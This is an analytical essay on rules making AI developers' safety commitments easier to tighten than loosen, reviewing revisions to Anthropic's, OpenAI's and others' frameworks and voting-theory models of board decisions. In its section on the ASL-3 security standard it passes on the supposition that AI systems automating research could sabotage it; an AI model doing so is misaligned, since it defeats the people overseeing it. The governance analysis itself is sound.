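# Amendment rules that make AI safety commitments easy to tighten and hard to loosen

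## What an asymmetric amendment rule is

An asymmetric amendment rule requires less process to tighten a commitment than to relax it. For example, an online gambling customer in Britain who has set a deposit limit can lower it immediately. To raise it, the customer must ask, wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the request. Without that confirmation, the lower limit stays. The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* have required gambling companies to follow this procedure since October 31, 2025.

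The idea could also apply to AI safety commitments. Since 2023 the companies that develop the most capable AI models have published policies on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and the companies can change them. They have done so many times, sometimes making them stricter and sometimes weaker. An asymmetric amendment rule would let a developer strengthen its policy quickly but make any weakening slow, hard to pass or dependent on someone else's agreement.

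### Unequal hurdles and equal ones

Tightening a commitment means changing it to require more of the party it binds, and loosening it means changing it to require less. A rule that treats the two differently is also called a "one-way rule" or a "ratchet", after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction, either stricter or looser. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips with built-in rules about their use, raises the possibility of a ratchet that would only let the rules become more permissive. After a major accident, for instance, governments might allow only heavily restricted chips at first, then relax the restrictions step by step. A ratchet for safety commitments works toward stricter commitments, and it need not be absolute. An asymmetric amendment rule sets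 a higher requirement for loosening commitments than for tightening them, but still allows both.

Many rules are hard to change in both directions. Amending the US Constitution normally takes the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, whether the amendment introduces a prohibition on alcohol, as in 1919, or repeals one, as in 1933. Lawyers call this entrenchment. In *Why entrench?*, the legal scholar Nick Barber (2016) describes an area of law as entrenched when changing it takes a more arduous process than the institution's ordinary procedure for making law. In *Entrenching and Undercutting*, Perry (2015) uses "undercut" for the opposite case, where change is easier than under the ordinary procedure, such as when certain bills have a fast-track procedure.

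The simplest asymmetric amendment rule entrenches a commitment against loosening and leaves tightening to the default procedure. A stronger version also undercuts the default procedure for tightening. For example, a company might let its head of safety add a safeguard overnight, without the board vote that other policy changes need.

Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, defend a strong presumption that a law which takes a supermajority to repeal should have taken the same supermajority to pass. They argue that requiring a supermajority at passage improves the quality of entrenched laws, which compensates for the danger of making them hard to repeal. An asymmetric rule gives up that protection, because a bare majority can add a requirement that only a supermajority can remove. Their subject is legislatures binding their successors, which differs from a company binding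 itself, but both risk a hasty tightening that is hard to undo.

### The five devices

Rule makers can create the difference in height with five devices, singly or together.

The most familiar kind of asymmetric rule is an unequal vote requirement. Massachusetts can acquire land for conservation by ordinary legislation, but the state constitution's *Articles of Amendment* require a two-thirds vote of each branch of the legislature to dispose of that land or put it to another use.

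A waiting period is a fixed delay between announcing a change and putting it into effect. The gambling customer can raise a limit without anyone's permission but must wait 24 hours. In the response to the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation*, officials defended this period as long enough to allow reflection and prevent impulsive decisions.

Outside consent means approval by a person or body that the bound party does not control. For example, the operator of an American nuclear plant must get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before changing its emergency plan, unless it performs and keeps an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness.

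An asymmetric rule can also put the burden of proof on the side that wants to loosen a commitment. In Massachusetts, anyone seeking the release of conservation land must not only win a two-thirds vote but also submit a study of the alternatives and usually provide replacement land, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Energy and Environmental Affairs' *Article 97 & An Act Preserving Open Space in the Commonwealth*. People who want the land left as it is have no comparable duty.

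The last device is a default that applies if nobody acts. US law restricts some gasoline blends in summer because they contribute to smog. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can waive the restrictions when fuel is short, but for at most 20 days at a time (Roll Call, *EPA issues summer waiver for higher ethanol gas*, 2026). The restrictions then return unless the agency issues a new waiver. A default can also favor loosening. For example, a safety requirement that expires after two years unless the board renews it will lapse if the board forgets about it.

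### What an AI developer would be locking in

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Many of the actions in them are conditional. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these "if-then commitments" as protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined level of capability.

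Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model until it can.

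The level of dangerous ability in the "if" is a capability threshold, and the protections in the "then" are required safeguards. Real frameworks follow the same pattern with vaguer wording. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs such safeguards during development as well. (OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

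Raising a required safeguard tightens the commitment, but raising a capability threshold loosens it, because models can then become more dangerous before any safeguard applies. Suppose a developer requires extra protection for any model that scores 60% or more on a test of weapons knowledge. A model that scores 50% needs none. If the developer lowers the threshold to 40%, that model needs the extra protection, and so does every other model that scores between 40% and 60%. Bengio and colleagues list xAI and Magic as developers that tie thresholds to benchmark scores.

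Other changes are harder to classify. If the developer lowers the threshold to 40% but also weakens the safeguard, the model at 50% gains some protection while a model at 70% loses some. Whether the policy as a whole has become stricter depends on how much weight each model deserves. A developer could also loosen the commitment by keeping the 60% threshold but switching to a harder test. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards apply once tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near. Shrinking that buffer would loosen the commitment even if the definition of the ability stayed the same.

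An amendment rule can only protect text that commits the developer to something. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) pairs each capability threshold with two sets of measures, the company's own plans and its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, so making one of them stricter would not by itself tighten anything that binds Anthropic, and a rule that made them hard to loosen would protect very little.

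### Four questions for any such rule

Some procedure has to sort proposals into tightening and loosening, and anyone who wants to avoid the higher hurdle may try to game it. Respondents told the Gambling Commission that customers could escape the cooling-off period for raising a deposit limit by applying a new limit of a different duration. Someone who replaces a limit of £10 a day with one of £100 a week can deposit £100 today without formally raising the daily limit. The Commission answered that any switch producing an immediate increase counts as an increase, as does removing a limit, and that the most restrictive limit continues to apply during the wait.

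Changes to AI frameworks are harder to sort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some developers had made their commitments less specific or weaker without clear justification. Some of those changes may reflect learning, or may affect only what a company discloses, not what it does. Without change logs or stated reasons, outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening. Developers also make some revisions without announcing them, which *Silent Revision* (2026) examines. If the developer alone classifies its changes, it may rarely have to meet the stricter requirements for loosening. The nuclear rule partly addresses this problem by requiring the plant operator, who makes the first judgment, to keep the analysis behind it.

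Asymmetric rules differ in who must consent to loosening, so they offer very different protections. The gambling customer consents personally, a day later. Massachusetts requires a larger share of the same legislature, and the NRC is a separate body with its own responsibilities. A two-thirds vote of a company's board guards against a narrow or hurried decision, but it protects much less when all the directors face the same commercial pressure. The Safety Advisory Group, which oversees OpenAI's framework, consists of the company's own leaders, so its agreement would not be outside consent.

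One way around an asymmetric amendment rule is an exemption, which permits departures from a rule without changing its text. The fuel waivers of 2026 show how exemptions can be extended. The EPA issued a broad waiver on March 25, citing disruption to oil supplies from the conflict in the Middle East. *National Fuel Waiver to Create Single National Gasoline Pool* (2026), an EPA letter dated July 30, renewed the relief for another 20 days from August 9. In it, the agency said it intended to keep issuing new waivers until the emergency ended. The 20-day default made the agency restate its reasons each time, but it did not bring the summer restrictions back quickly.

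A party can also avoid an asymmetric amendment rule by leaving the whole arrangement instead of amending it. The Gambling Commission rejected a much longer cooling-off period partly because customers might respond by removing their limits or never setting any. A developer can likewise abandon a voluntary framework, and a stricter rule against loosening gives it more reason to do so, or to promise less at the outset.

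An asymmetric amendment rule has to restrict changes to the rule itself. Suppose a board adopts a policy under which loosening needs a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority can repeal the two-thirds clause. A bare majority can then loosen any safeguard by voting twice, first to repeal the clause and then to relax the safeguard. To prevent this, the clause has to cover its own repeal or be somewhere the party it binds cannot change it. Massachusetts put its two-thirds requirement in the state constitution, which an ordinary statute cannot change. The 24-hour wait is in the Gambling Commission's standards, which neither the customer nor the gambling company can rewrite.

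Anthropic's policy already contains a promise that is in substance a ratchet, allowing safeguards to be tightened but not loosened. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company writes that specifics may change but that it will "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". But the policy is voluntary, and a further revision could change this promise too. Anthropic describes the policy as a "living document" and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

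## How AI developers have revised their safety frameworks

Anthropic uses the same procedure to tighten its safety framework as to loosen it. Under version 3.4 of the framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. The board does not need the Trust's agreement. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog, but it does not have to give advance notice. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

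That update both tightened and loosened Anthropic's commitments. It requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from the public version of a Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. It also lets Anthropic show the complete report to as few as 200 employees, where the previous version required sharing it with all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The board could approve both changes in one decision. Under an asymmetric amendment rule, the second change would have had to go through a separate, harder process.

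OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has a single route for changes. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

Developers differ widely in what they publish about a revision. Anthropic has released a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of its eight revisions. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have published lists of changes. Google DeepMind explained version 3.0 of its framework in prose and version 3.1 with a list. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, according to *Silent Revision*, although rules in California and the European Union now require developers to account for material changes. Developers also replaced nine files with altered versions under the same web address or version label, and two of the replacements changed the substance of a commitment.

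### Promises that favor stricter safeguards

Anthropic's policy promises "equally or more robust" protections against chemical and biological weapons, but some of its other limits on loosening are softer. For example, Anthropic writes that it will try not to revise the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for improving safety, "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them". This covers only one reason for lowering a goal, and outsiders would struggle to detect it, because a company that is about to miss a target can usually say that its understanding has changed. Outsiders can still compare old and new goals, because *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each goal that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal, set in February 2026, was to have a method for finding weaknesses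 in the company's own safeguards by January 1, 2027. Anthropic completed it on October 6, 2026.

Anthropic's own history shows why it might want such a norm. Its first policy, from 2023, required a round of safety tests every three months, and the company once finished three days late. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter schedule had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The first policy also called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic acknowledged that one set of its tests was not designed to establish that buffer. Version 2.0 dropped the figure because, the company said, the science could not support a precise buffer. These reasons may well be sound, but in both cases Anthropic relaxed a requirement that it had just failed to meet.

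Version 3.4 also requires more approval for some decisions. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and decide whether to go ahead with a model. But both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report if the decision rests in major part on the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risk, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis. The Trust can therefore veto reliance on this argument, but it cannot veto changes to the policy's text, so the board could delete the approval requirement after only consulting the Trust.

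Anthropic's day-to-day practices have a weaker safeguard. When a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic must either keep it or report the change, and must make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

### Which way the revisions went

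For *Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and everything the companies had published to explain changes to them. Seven had released more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved elsewhere or appeared for the first time.

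Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company or what had to happen after a test result. Under one coding rule, cutting a list of four named dangers to three is a material change if the framework promised tests "including" those four, but not if the list followed the words "for example".

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. The table shows the larger revisions by the six best-known developers. The last column gives the share of all material changes, including new commitments, that a reader could not fully identify from the company's own explanation.

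| Revision | Company's explanation | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 47 | 10 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 56 | 4 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 30 | 2 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 17 | 7 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 6 | 10 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 11 | 13 | 67% |
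| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | List | 9 | 4 | 86% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 17 | 10 | n/a |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 24 | 10 | n/a |

The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counted as tightening, loosening would make up 48% of all material changes. The figure also includes changes that both tightened and loosened a commitment, which count as weakening under Zhu's classification rules. Without those, the share falls to 70%. The count also gives every change the same weight, so dropping a promise to pause development counts as much as dropping a detail about reporting. Developers have often loosened existing commitments, but these figures do not show that the frameworks have become weaker overall.

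Zhu then found that for 252 of the 392 material changes that had an explanation (64%), someone who read only the company's explanation would not learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. In 134 of these cases the company named the kind of commitment involved, and in the other 118 it did not mention the change at all. For instance, when OpenAI replaced its beta framework, it replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions this change.

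Companies were less open about loosening than about tightening. If partly announced changes are again counted as unannounced, 70% of weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions that had an explanation, all except Anthropic's first. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be advocates of the new features. The comparison includes only 54 strengthenings, and changes within a single revision are not independent of one another, so Zhu's significance test (p = 0.022) overstates how certain the gap is.

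Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model made the first pass, Zhu reviewed the disputed and doubtful cases, and other runs of Claude models checked the results. On a sample of fifty items, two of the checking models classed 77% and 78% of changes as weakenings, compared with 85% in Zhu's codes. The models agreed with Zhu much less about what a company had announced. Agreement on that question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because the models drew the line between "announced" and "partly announced" differently. The finding about direction is therefore more reliable than the finding about disclosure. It would still be worth having people repeat the coding, especially because Anthropic makes the Claude models and its own revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings.

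Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it tightens or loosens the framework. An asymmetric amendment rule would need such a list, because nobody can apply stricter requirements to a loosening they have not noticed. Zhu checked one redline in full, for Anthropic's version 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes, while the company's prose summaries omitted two. But a redline does not show which edits matter, and this one left the direction of two of the five changes unclear.

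### Narrowing a standard shortly before applying it

In May 2025 Anthropic loosened a security standard eight days before announcing that the standard was in effect. The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard describes how well the company must protect the weights of its more dangerous models against theft. It had never required protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. On May 14, version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy widened this exception to all state-compromised insiders and to "sophisticated insiders" in general. On May 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes those protections.

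Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote". It argued that the biological and chemical danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the model anyway. The standard also covered AI systems that could automate some of Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic argued that the main danger there was sabotage by the systems themselves, which did not generally depend on theft.

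The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in a post of May 23, 2025, collected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*. He read the new exception as covering any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", which could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal groups commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its employees may not be secure against those groups either. Thieves might also want the model for commercial reasons, and it could then spread to people who would misuse it. A stolen model that could speed up AI research would help less careful developers catch up.

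Greenblatt also worried about the timing. The policy required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security in place as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model needed it, so he questioned why the company would change the standard a week before the release if it had already met the old one. He listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that would have been too burdensome to keep up, but outsiders could not check them. He thought the immediate stakes were fairly low, praised Anthropic for publishing its changes and considered most other companies' policies worse.

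Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher, replied that a last-minute change can be reasonable, because a company that writes a policy years ahead does not understand the risks well and may honestly conclude, as it learns more, that a lower standard is enough. He conceded that a company with biased judgment would do the same, and that outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart. He saw that as a reason to want something stronger than voluntary policies, but not to treat them as if they were already binding.

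Greenblatt answered that safety policies are useful largely because people can comment on them in advance and press for better ones, and that a late change removes that opportunity. He proposed a norm "that you shouldn't substantially weaken a policy right as it is being applied". He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes break the norm, but said that by default people should think somewhat worse of a company that does, particularly if it gives no satisfactory explanation. Anthropic had explained its reasons for the change but not for the timing.

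Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic to this, and suggested that companies set a period for public comment before a change takes effect. This waiting period would address much of Greenblatt's concern while still letting companies act on what they had learned. Even a two-week period would have kept the old standard in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic would then have had to meet that standard, postpone the release or openly make an exception. The redline Anthropic published for version 2.2 could not have the same effect, because it showed the public the edit only once it was already in force.

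Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In March 2025, it dropped this promise in version 2.1 of its policy, saying the promise added unnecessary complexity. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, objected that the company later released a model it classified as risky without meeting a requirement it had once accepted. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its commitment, since it had changed the text. If loosening a policy takes only an ordinary board decision, a company can avoid a violation by amending the policy first.

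### Dropping the unilateral pause

Anthropic's largest revision removed the promise its policy was best known for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop regardless of what its competitors did, with a limited exception if they went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, replaced this commitment with the present split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. GovAI observed that the old policy had presented some of those recommendations as unilateral commitments.

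Anthropic's argument is based on a collective action problem. The public cares about the total risk from all developers, and Anthropic controls only its own share. If it paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

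Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and worked on the revision, gave a fuller defense based on experience with the old policy. He credits that policy with at least one success, getting many departments to cooperate on making the models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around their safeguards). He doubts this would have happened otherwise. That goal was ambitious but achievable, unlike the requirements for the next levels, which implied protecting the models against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might need this protection within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought either would be a bad idea for one company acting alone.

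Karnofsky also argued that the pledge distorted the company's judgment. If a company must stop when it finds that a model is dangerous, its staff are under pressure to find that the model is safe. The early plans had also assumed that models would cross a recognizable line into danger. But Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a pause may be right in some future circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone can define them in advance.

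Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, which he called "obviously unworkable", but argued that the company had broken a promise. His comments are collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers. He thought this impression had helped the company recruit staff and quiet critics, and that Anthropic should answer for breaking its word even though the new policy was better.

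Habryka pointed to an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger later replied that he had only said the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thought the exchange was a poor example. But he conceded that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments seem far more rigid than they turned out to be, and he thought this reflected poor judgment. Both Habryka and Thomas said Karnofsky had been consistent from the start.

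Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the policy later. He still concluded that the company had broken important promises that people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for anyone to trust AI companies or for the companies to cooperate with each other and with governments. He wrote that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He also objected to Karnofsky's defense, which treats public backlash as a drawback of making rigid commitments. Mowshowitz argued that the prospect of a backlash was what enforced the commitments, because a voluntary policy has no other penalty.

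This is the more serious objection for anyone designing an amendment rule. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, made the underlying point that people make commitments so that others can rely on them when conditions turn unfavorable. Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that conditions had turned unfavorable, since governments and competitors had not followed its lead. Either the company had promised something that no single developer should promise, as Karnofsky and Habryka both believe, or it gave way under the kind of pressure the promise was supposed to withstand, or both.

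Anthropic discussed the unilateral pledge at length when it explained version 3.0, but Zhu found that the explanation omitted 27 of the 86 material changes. One omitted change was the removal of a promise to maintain a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 was also one of the three revisions for which Anthropic published no redline.

Anthropic delayed a model even after removing its duty to pause. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is six weeks, and Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January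 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and this significantly hurt the company. Six weeks is a weak test of that, and the pause covers only release, while the old pledge also covered training. Still, the delay counts against the view that only a binding promise would ever make the company wait.

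Critics also asked Karnofsky what the commitments were worth if Anthropic could revise them at any time. He answered that revising them was not easy in practice, since he had begun pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year. According to Thomas, employees could read drafts for at least three months before the release. But this all happened inside the company, and the public received the new policy on the day it took effect.

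Karnofsky would like future revisions to meet some resistance, though less than this one did. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. A rule that makes commitments harder to loosen than to tighten would build that presumption into the amendment process.

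## When unequal hurdles make sense

Karnofsky argues against presuming that loosening is bad. His argument is strongest if wrongly relaxing a safeguard does about as much harm as wrongly keeping it. If wrongly relaxing it does much more harm, a board that judges every proposal on its merits may still need more than a simple majority to loosen.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose nine directors vote on a proposal to relax a safeguard. They all want to relax it if and only if doing so is safe, but they judge the evidence differently. Each director is right with probability p, whether or not the proposal is safe, and their errors are independent. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best way to combine such votes.

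Each vote for loosening multiplies the odds that it is safe by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides the odds by the same factor. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the margin m between the two sides matters. The board should loosen if the odds that this is safe are at least as high as the cost of an unsafe loosening divided by the cost of refusing a safe one. In logarithms, the condition is:

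m × ln(p/(1 − p)) ≥ ln(cost of unsafe loosening / cost of refusing safe loosening) + ln(odds that loosening is unsafe)

The last term represents the odds before anyone votes. Suppose these are even, which makes the term zero. Suppose also that each director is right 70% of the time and that approving an unsafe loosening is ten times as bad as refusing a safe one. Then m must be at least 2.30/0.85, or about 2.7. The smallest margin above that in a vote of nine is three, so loosening needs six votes. A vote of 5 to 4 would leave a 30% chance that loosening is unsafe, which is too high given how much worse that mistake is.

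| Vote for loosening | Odds that loosening is safe |
|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 6 to 3 | 12.7 to 1 |
| 7 to 2 | 69 to 1 |
| 8 to 1 | 377 to 1 |
| 9 to 0 | 2,050 to 1 |

This example treats safe and unsafe proposals as equally likely, so the six-vote hurdle comes entirely from the difference in harm between the two possible mistakes. If three quarters of such proposals were unsafe, loosening would need seven votes, and if nine in ten were safe, five would be enough. With even odds, not even a unanimous vote would justify loosening if wrongly loosening were more than 2,050 times as bad as wrongly refusing to. Nitzan and Paroush show that in such a case the decision maker should ignore the advisers. A developer that considers a catastrophe thousands of times worse than a delay would therefore need better evidence than nine opinions of this quality.

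The same calculation applies to tightening. If leaving out a necessary safeguard does ten times as much harm as adding an unnecessary one, the board should add a safeguard whenever at least four of the nine directors think it necessary. When exactly four vote in favor, there is a 70% chance that the safeguard is unnecessary, but the board adopts it anyway because leaving out a necessary one would be so much worse. If unnecessary safeguards turn out to be expensive or very hard to remove, the ratio of the two harms falls. Below about 2.3, a simple majority is the best rule for both tightening and loosening.

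The formula gives less support to fixed fractions such as two thirds. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List 2002) explains that the strength of the evidence in a vote depends on the margin and each voter's competence, not on the number of voters or the proportion in favor. Under the same assumptions, a body of 90 people would need only 47 votes to loosen a commitment. A two-thirds requirement for a group that large needs another justification, such as a suspicion that its members tend to make the same mistakes.

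### When directors make the same mistake

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters are competent and independent, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). Directors of one company are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same test results and all know what a delayed release would cost. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) replaces the independence assumption with a model in which every vote depends on a shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors cannot correct the mistake.

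In the extreme case, commercial pressure makes all nine directors right or wrong together. A unanimous vote then provides only as much evidence as one director's vote, so the odds that loosening is safe are 2.3 to 1 instead of 2,050 to 1. Those odds are well below the required 10 to 1, and raising the hurdle from six votes to nine would not improve them.

Requiring an outsider's consent would help. If the outsider is right at least 81% of the time and makes errors independently of the board, their agreement raises the odds to at least 10 to 1. Agreement from two independent outsiders who are each right 70% of the time would also be enough. But an outsider who depends on the company for income, or sees only the company's summary of the evidence, may repeat the board's mistake.

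Pressure could also affect each director separately. Suppose each votes to loosen 90% of the time when loosening is safe and 60% of the time when it is not, and their errors are otherwise independent. A vote in favor now multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.5, while a vote against divides them by four. A vote of 8 to 1 gives odds of about 6 to 1, and only a unanimous vote passes the 10 to 1 mark. A larger majority can therefore correct for a bias that affects each director separately, but not for an error they all share.

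Requiring unanimity as a general precaution can lead directors to set aside their own doubts when they vote. A doubtful director's vote matters only if the other eight vote to loosen. The director may conclude that eight colleagues are unlikely to be wrong and vote with them, and the board then loses the warning. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, prove more generally that in a group whose members want the same outcome, it is rational for everyone to vote according to their own information only if the required majority is the best one for that group.

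### How a rule gets stuck

So far the directors have disagreed only about facts, but they may also disagree about how cautious the company should be. Suppose a board has seven members who each prefer a different level of strictness, from 1 to 7. Four votes can tighten the rule by one step, and six can loosen it by one step. If the rule starts at 4, three members want it stricter and three want it looser, so neither side has enough votes to change it.

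Then a scare raises every member's preferred level by 2, so they want levels from 3 to 9. Five vote to raise the rule to 5, and then four vote to raise it to 6, where it stops because only three want to go higher. When the scare passes, preferences return to what they were. Five members now want to loosen the rule, but loosening it takes six votes. The rule stays at 6, even if the scare was a false alarm and five of the seven members know it.

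This lock-in cannot hold the rule above 6. A scare twice as large would raise the rule to 8, but afterwards at least six members would support each step back down to 6. Repeated scares cannot lock the rule in above 6 either, as long as preferences return to normal between them.

The rule gets stuck because the two hurdles leave a gap. When five members want a looser rule and two do not, neither side has enough votes to change it. The nine directors in the earlier example could not get stuck this way because, on any choice between two levels of strictness, either at least six of them favor the looser one or at least four favor the stricter one. To close the gap on the board of seven, two members would need the power to tighten. The rule would then adjust freely in both directions, from 6 before the scare to 8 and back to 6, but two members could always impose more strictness than the others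 wanted.

A lasting change in preferences causes a different problem. Suppose the board of seven never has a scare, but its members gradually learn that the danger is smaller than they thought, and each wants one step less strictness every year. The rule stays at 4 for two years, then falls one step a year, staying two steps stricter than the middle member wants. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* similarly concludes that if voters' views keep shifting the same way, an entrenched constitution ends up no more stable than ordinary law, and less popular. A high hurdle against loosening therefore works better against temporary pressure than against a steady change of mind.

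### Limits for a known temptation

Economists have studied a similar problem in people who save too little. Someone who expects to be tempted to overspend could commit to an exact budget, but an unexpected expense might give them a good reason to break it. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) shows that, under a condition on how needs vary, such a person does best to commit to a minimum level of saving and remain free to save more.

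In the model, a person divides money between now and later. The amount needed now varies, and nobody else can check it. When the time comes, the person also gives the future less weight than planned. Suppose there is $100 to divide, and needs are spread evenly between half and one and a half times the average. A person with average needs would plan to spend $50 now. If temptation reduces the future's weight to 80% of what was planned, that person spends about $56 instead, and a person with the greatest needs spends $65 rather than $60. With a standard (logarithmic) measure of satisfaction, the best rule is to allow any spending now up to about $56. If the weight falls to 60%, the best limit falls to about $52.

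The spending limit works because some choices can only come from temptation. At a weight of 80%, a tempted person whose needs are 1.3 times the average behaves like an untempted person whose needs are more than 1.6 times the average, and in this example nobody has needs that high. A limit that stops this spending must also hold back some people with real needs, so the best limit balances the two effects. There is no similar case for limiting saving, because a tempted person never saves too much.

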